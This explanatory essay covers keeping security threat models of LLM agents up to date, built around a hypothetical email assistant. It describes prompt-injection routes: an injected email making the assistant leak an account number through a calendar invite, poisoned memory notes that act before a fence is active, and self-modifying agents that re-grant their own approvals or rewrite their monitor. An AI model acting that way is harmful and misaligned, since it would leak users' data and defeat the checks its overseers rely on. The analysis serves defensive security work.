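Reviewing a new component by itself can miss risks that arise when it is combined with existing components. Dongol points out that the email summariser is secure if it can only read the inbox or only fetch web pages, but leaks if it can do both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about a file reader and an email sender, which are harmless separately but can together send private files to a stranger.

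| Change | What it affects in the threat model | Work on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | How often the attacker's text misleads the model, and the trusted computing base if the design trusts the model | Re-measure attack and completion rates, and re-read the conditions of any proof about model behaviour |
| New or updated tool | What a hijacked model can do, and sometimes what the attacker can see | Re-prove that the monitor covers the tool, then re-measure |
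| Wider permission | How much harm one injected call can do | Re-prove any claim that relied on the old limit |
| Memory that outlasts a session | The assumption that a new session clears the attacker's text | Re-prove |
| New data source | Who can put text into the model's context | Re-read who can write to it, and re-prove if the plan treats it as trusted |
| New protocol version | Assumptions about logins, sessions and consent | Re-read every statement that cites the protocol, and re-measure if the software behaves differently |
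| Newly published attack | What the attacker knows, or a power that the adversary model left out | Re-measure, and re-prove only if the attack uses a power outside the model |

Some changes to a system do not alter the assistant's code. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists search-index updates, altered settings and changes by vendors among the causes of drift in an agent's behaviour. If a provider replaces a hosted model but keeps its name, the assistant's code commit stays the same. The version binding should therefore identify the model, the tools and the settings as well as the code.

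Tool updates are easy to miss for a similar reason. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo et al., 2026) examined seven agent frameworks and found that a tool can keep its permissions after its code changes. The tool's name, description and input format may stay the same, so nothing prompts the user or the language model to check it again. Asking the user to confirm each call doesn't solve this, because the user approves the call, not the code that will run.

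A permission can even go out of date during a single task. An agent may check it at the first step and rely on it at the fifth, after the user has withdrawn it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, agent frameworks rarely check again.

### Version 1.1 adds a tool

Suppose version 1.0 of the email assistant can read Alice's inbox, look up her account number, fetch web pages and send mail. Its fence revokes Fetch and Send as soon as the assistant reads an email. The developers claim that when Alice asks for a summary, nothing the attacker receives depends on her account number. They can claim this because the plan for a summary makes no outgoing calls. Dongol shows that relative security amounts to noninterference for such a plan, at least against an attacker who sees only the messages that arrive.

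Version 1.1 adds Invite, a tool that sends a calendar invitation to any address, but nobody adds it to the fence. Let I be the set of tools that an injected instruction can call, and R the set that the fence revokes. The fence theorem requires

I ⊆ R.

In version 1.0, I and R were both {Fetch, Send}. In version 1.1, I also contains Invite but R does not, so the condition fails. An attacker can now send an email instructing the assistant to invite the attacker to a meeting and use the account number as the title.

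| Part of the entry | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools an injection can call | Fetch, Send | Fetch, Send, Invite |
| Tools the fence revokes | Fetch, Send | Fetch, Send |
| Claim about the account number | Nothing the attacker receives depends on it | Withdrawn, because an invitation can carry it |
| Evidence | The fence theorem | None |

The developers can restore the claim in version 1.1.1 by adding Invite to the fence, but the assistant then can't read a meeting request and send an invitation in reply. The developers could instead ask Alice to approve the exact text and recipient of each invitation, but that would need a different proof. Dongol's proof for exact approvals doesn't cover an attacker who can see when messages arrive.

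### Version 1.2 adds memory

Version 1.2 lets the assistant save notes and loads them at the start of later sessions. This breaks the theorem's assumption that a new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted text. Checking the tool list doesn't reveal this, because the fence still covers every tool. A stranger's email can now get the assistant to save an instruction to send the account number to the attacker's website. In the next session, the monitor restores the tools and the runtime loads the note. The model can then follow the instruction before the assistant reads any email, while the fence isn't yet in place.

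| Part of the entry | Version 1.1.1 | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can write | Emails and web pages | Emails, web pages and, through the assistant, its saved notes |
| A new session clears the attacker's text | True | False |
| Claim about the account number | Nothing the attacker receives depends on it | Withdrawn |
| Evidence | The fence theorem | None |

In version 1.2.1, the monitor treats loading a note as an untrusted read, and the theorem applies again. But if the runtime loads the notes at the start of every session, the fence goes up immediately and the assistant can never fetch a page, send mail or issue an invitation. To avoid this, the runtime would have to load notes only for tasks that need them.

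### Version 2.0 replaces the language model

Version 2.0 changes only the language model. The fence theorem holds for every model behaviour it permits, so its proof is still valid. Suppose that in tests of version 1.2.1, 12 of 300 adaptive attacks put false information into a summary, and the assistant completed 95% of ordinary requests. Those results are no longer valid, because they describe the old model.

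| Part of the entry | Version 1.2.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the account number | Nothing the attacker receives depends on it | Unchanged |
| Evidence | The fence theorem | The fence theorem, after the developers re-read its conditions |
| Attacks that falsify a summary | 4% | Unknown |
| Ordinary requests completed | 95% | Unknown |

Testers could start by sending the same 300 emails to the new model, but they wrote those emails to beat the old one. A real attacker would tailor new emails to the new model, so the testers should too.

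The developers also need to check that the new model satisfies the theorem's assumption that neither the secrets nor the monitor's answers affect when the model obeys an injected instruction. The theorem doesn't cover a model that reacts to a refusal by trying something else. The runtime can prevent that reaction by keeping refusals out of the model's context, but the model may still react to a secret it has read.

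The new model may also write the plans, which Dongol assumes are correct. If the new planner adds a step that emails Alice's account details to the sender, the reference agent sends them too, so the leak counts as intended under relative security. When the task is to write a summary, ordinary code could reject any plan that calls Fetch, Send or Invite.

A change may reveal a weakness that an earlier change caused. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) separates the stage at which a failure becomes visible from the stage that made it possible. Suppose the developers had never added Invite to the fence, and the old model happened to ignore the emails that exploited the omission. The leak might then first appear in version 2.0. Going back to the old model would stop those particular emails from causing a leak, but the hole from version 1.1 would remain.

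### Comparing threat models

The developers can only do this work if they notice the change. Apache Magpie lists events that require its maintainers to revise its threat model, but people have to spot many of them. Ravindra's 2026 talk, *Detecting Security Posture Drift in AI-Driven Software Development via Continuous Threat Modeling*, proposes automating part of this with a program that derives a threat model from a system's code, infrastructure and configuration, then compares it with the one for an earlier version.

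Comparing threat models can reveal more than comparing code. For version 1.1, a code comparison might show a few dozen harmless-looking lines that connect to a calendar service. A threat-model comparison should show a new path from the model's context to any email address, with no safeguard on it. The talk's abstract mentions real examples of AI-assisted infrastructure changes but gives no measured results, so it is unclear how many important changes the method catches or how many false alarms it raises.

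Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, tested a simpler kind of comparison. They keep a structured record of what an agent is allowed to do, including its tools, permissions, memory, approval rules and logs. They argue that an agent's powers can grow while its model, code and software dependencies seem unchanged, for example when someone gives it a login with broader access. They wrote records for 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to them, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their program detected all 33 changes and identified the type of each.

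That result is nearly guaranteed, because every change altered a field that the program compares. It doesn't show whether a busy team would keep the record accurate. Dutta and Moharir warn that incomplete records can hide risks, and they give no false-alarm rate.

The record includes a hash of each tool's description, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the description does. The tool updates that Kan and colleagues studied don't change the description, so this hash would stay the same. A hash of the code would change and could trigger a review, but the review would still be needed to determine whether the update is malicious or routine.

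### Assumptions with triggers

Developers can also start from the threat model's assumptions instead of the code. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed models of catastrophic risks from AI. These models are much broader than a threat model for one assistant, but they go out of date in the same way. The report proposes that modellers record each assumption with its evidence and their confidence in it, so that they can see which assumptions new information puts in doubt.

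For the email assistant, such a register might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Review when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fence covers every tool an injection can call | The release's tool list | High | A release adds or updates a tool |
| A new session clears the attacker's text | Code review | High | Any component starts storing text |
| Strangers can't write to the calendar | The calendar's settings | Medium | Alice or the provider changes the settings |
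| Few attacks falsify a summary | Tests on one model | Low | The model changes, or someone publishes a better attack |

The first two rows would have triggered reviews of versions 1.1 and 1.2.

Workshop participants didn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that updates should follow events as well as a calendar. Such events include the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack campaign, fresh evaluation results and the failure of a core assumption. A fixed schedule can be too slow when things change quickly, and can waste effort when nothing has changed. But updating after an event requires someone to notice it, and the developers of an assistant built on a hosted model may not know when the provider changes the model.

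Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking only some components, or only what has changed, when a full review is impractical. This makes sense for many changes but is risky for tools, because a reviewer who looked only at the web tool, or only at the inbox, would miss the leak that appears when the assistant has both. The report doesn't test the register or the triggers, so there is no evidence yet that teams using them miss fewer changes.

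### Tests that grow with the threat model

*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) turns each threat model into a short, runnable configuration that names the component the attacker controls, the attack to use and the condition that counts as success. For example, the attacker might control an online shop's product catalogue and succeed if the agent reveals the customer's personal details. Developers can try a different attacker by editing a few lines.

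The success condition needs as much upkeep as the attacks. If the tests for version 1.0 check only web requests and sent mail for the account number, they will report no leaks in version 1.1 even when an invitation contains the number. The developers have to add invitations to the condition before they can rely on the result.

Boisvert and colleagues' results also show why version 2.0 needs fresh tests against every attacker. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against two older models with no added defence.

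| Attacker | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who tries to get unauthorised compensation or upgrades from an airline | 29.3% | 2.7% |
| A shop catalogue that tries to extract the user's personal details | 34.8% | 39.1% |

A developer who tested the agent only against the dishonest customer would have thought that switching from GPT-4o to Claude made it much safer, but the switch would have made it slightly more vulnerable to the hostile catalogue. These models are out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but switching to a new model could still make an agent safer against one adversary and more vulnerable to another.

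Comparisons between the two rows are less reliable. Boisvert and colleagues present the rise from 2.7% to 39.1% as the effect of changing the threat model in an airline setting. But their results table lists the catalogue attack under a retail setting, with a different type of agent, so the rise may have several causes. The paper shows that adding attacks is easy, but it doesn't measure whether teams that keep adding them find weaknesses sooner.

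### Assurance cases with versioned evidence

Claims that depend on test results also need to be updated when new results come in. Lee and colleagues propose three pieces of software for keeping an assurance case up to date. A builder updates the case after each design change or round of tests. A validator checks that the case is complete and that the controls still work. A registry keeps the approved versions, so an auditor can see what the developers claimed at the time.

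If each piece of evidence names the version it came from, a program can find the claims that a new release puts in doubt. When version 2.0 comes out, the program would flag the 4% attack rate because it comes from version 1.2.1. It would also prompt someone to re-read the conditions of the fence theorem, without marking the proof as void. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a government system for evaluating tenders. The example shows how an assurance case might look in practice, but it doesn't measure how many outdated claims the software would catch.

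### Updates that nobody has judged

Automation can make a threat model look current when nobody has thought about the change. Suppose a program adds Invite to the list of tools and relabels the entry "version 1.1" but leaves the claim about the account number unchanged. This is worse than not updating the entry, because a reader who saw the old label would at least know to be careful.

A threat model that a program derives entirely from code has a related problem because it always matches the code, including any mistakes. Ravindra asks whether the deployed system still has the security its makers intended. Answering that requires comparing the system with a baseline that a person has approved, which code alone doesn't provide.

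*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a working filter at Uber that decides which requests a customer-facing agent should accept. Its rules have to change whenever the agent's prompts, tools or data sources do. A language model drafts the list of acceptable requests from the agent's code and product documents. The filter then monitors real traffic without blocking anything, and legitimate requests missing from the list are added to it.

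This keeps the rules close to what the agent does, which may differ from what it should do. If the agent has a tool that its makers included by mistake, a list drafted from its code may permit requests for that tool. Learning from traffic could also widen the list if the process classifies hostile requests as legitimate.

In tests, the filter approved 4.7% of the requests and responses it should have blocked, compared with 25.0% for a general-purpose filter. These figures don't measure whether the filter's updates are sound. Pal and colleagues also exclude indirect prompt injection, poisoned tools and poisoned memory from their tests. If an agent using the filter gained a tool for reading strangers' emails, the filter's rules might update automatically, but the published results wouldn't cover the new risk of prompt injection through those emails.

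A safer arrangement would let programs withdraw a claim but not restore one. When a tool changes, the program could mark the affected claims as unconfirmed and open a review. A named person would then have to confirm, narrow or drop each claim. This would slow some releases, and a tired reviewer might approve everything, but the record would at least show who made each decision.

### Agents that change between reviews

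Even a careful review of every release is not enough if the agent changes itself in between. Lin and colleagues describe the state of such an agent after t rounds of change as

θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ).

M is the language model's weights, C is stored text such as prompts and memories, T is the agent's tools, and W is the way its parts fit together. The next state is

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ),

where τ is what the agent saw and did, and r is the feedback it received. A threat model written for θ₀ may describe a very different agent from θ₅₀. The attacker can influence each step, because τ includes any text the attacker got the agent to read. In some designs, f is itself part of θ, so the agent can also rewrite the process that decides which changes to keep.

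In Lin and colleagues' tests of Hermes, the automatic security scanner blocked only one of the 40 attacks, presumably in a separate test from the one in which all 40 persisted.

An agent can also change too slowly for anyone to notice. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how agents with long-term memory drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with nothing unusual at any single step. The survey cites simulations in which behaviour had changed substantially after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that number as a rough estimate. A program that compares each state only with the previous one could miss this drift, so it should also compare the current state with the last one a person approved.

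For some agents, developers do not need to review every change. In version 1.2.1 of the email assistant, the monitor treats all saved notes as untrusted, so the fence theorem applies whatever the notes contain, even if the assistant rewrites them every day.

Tools that an agent writes for itself are harder to handle, because each one could repeat the mistake in version 1.1. The fence could cover new tools by default if it revoked every tool not on an approved list. But this works only if a new tool's code can't reach the network without going through the monitor, and if the agent can't edit the approved list or replace an approved tool's code.

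If an agent can edit the list of approved commands in its settings, revoking an approval after the agent reads untrusted text doesn't help, because the agent can grant the approval again. According to *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, the fence has to stop the agent from writing to its settings. It must also switch off automatic approval, which the plan may have turned on before the agent read the text.

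These methods need at least one part that the agent can't change, which a fully self-modifying agent lacks. Its developers can't rely on a proof about its original monitor, because they don't know whether that monitor is still running.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make some of this upkeep a legal duty for companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU. Article 13 requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and use the results at every stage from planning to maintenance. According to the Official Journal text reproduced by Springlex (2024), the assessment must be "documented and updated as appropriate during a support period". These duties apply from 11 December 2027. About two years before that date, the European Commission published preliminary answers to common questions about the Act, which it plans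 to update as necessary.

The assessment must consider at least the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use. The rest of the paragraph, quoted in Cyberday's *Article 13.3*, also requires it to indicate which of the Act's security requirements apply, how the manufacturer meets them and how it will handle vulnerabilities. A threat model could supply much of this, but the article requires a risk assessment and doesn't prescribe a format.

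The paragraph also sets no fixed interval for updates and lists no events that require them. The manufacturer of Alice's assistant would have to judge whether "as appropriate" covers a new invitation tool. CRA Guide's *Risk assessment*, an unofficial guide, recommends threat modelling as part of the assessment and says that new capabilities in a software update can prompt a reassessment. On that reading, versions 1.1 and 1.2 would both call for a reassessment. The case for version 2.0 is less clear because it adds no function, but a manufacturer whose assessment relied on the old model's attack rate would have good reason to update that assessment.

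Events outside the product can matter too. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a vendor's guide, explains that manufacturers must include the assessment in the technical documentation when the product goes on the market. They must then keep documenting relevant security matters, including vulnerabilities they learn about. If a researcher showed the manufacturer that an invitation could leak Alice's account number, the manufacturer would have to record it, even if the product had not changed since the last review.
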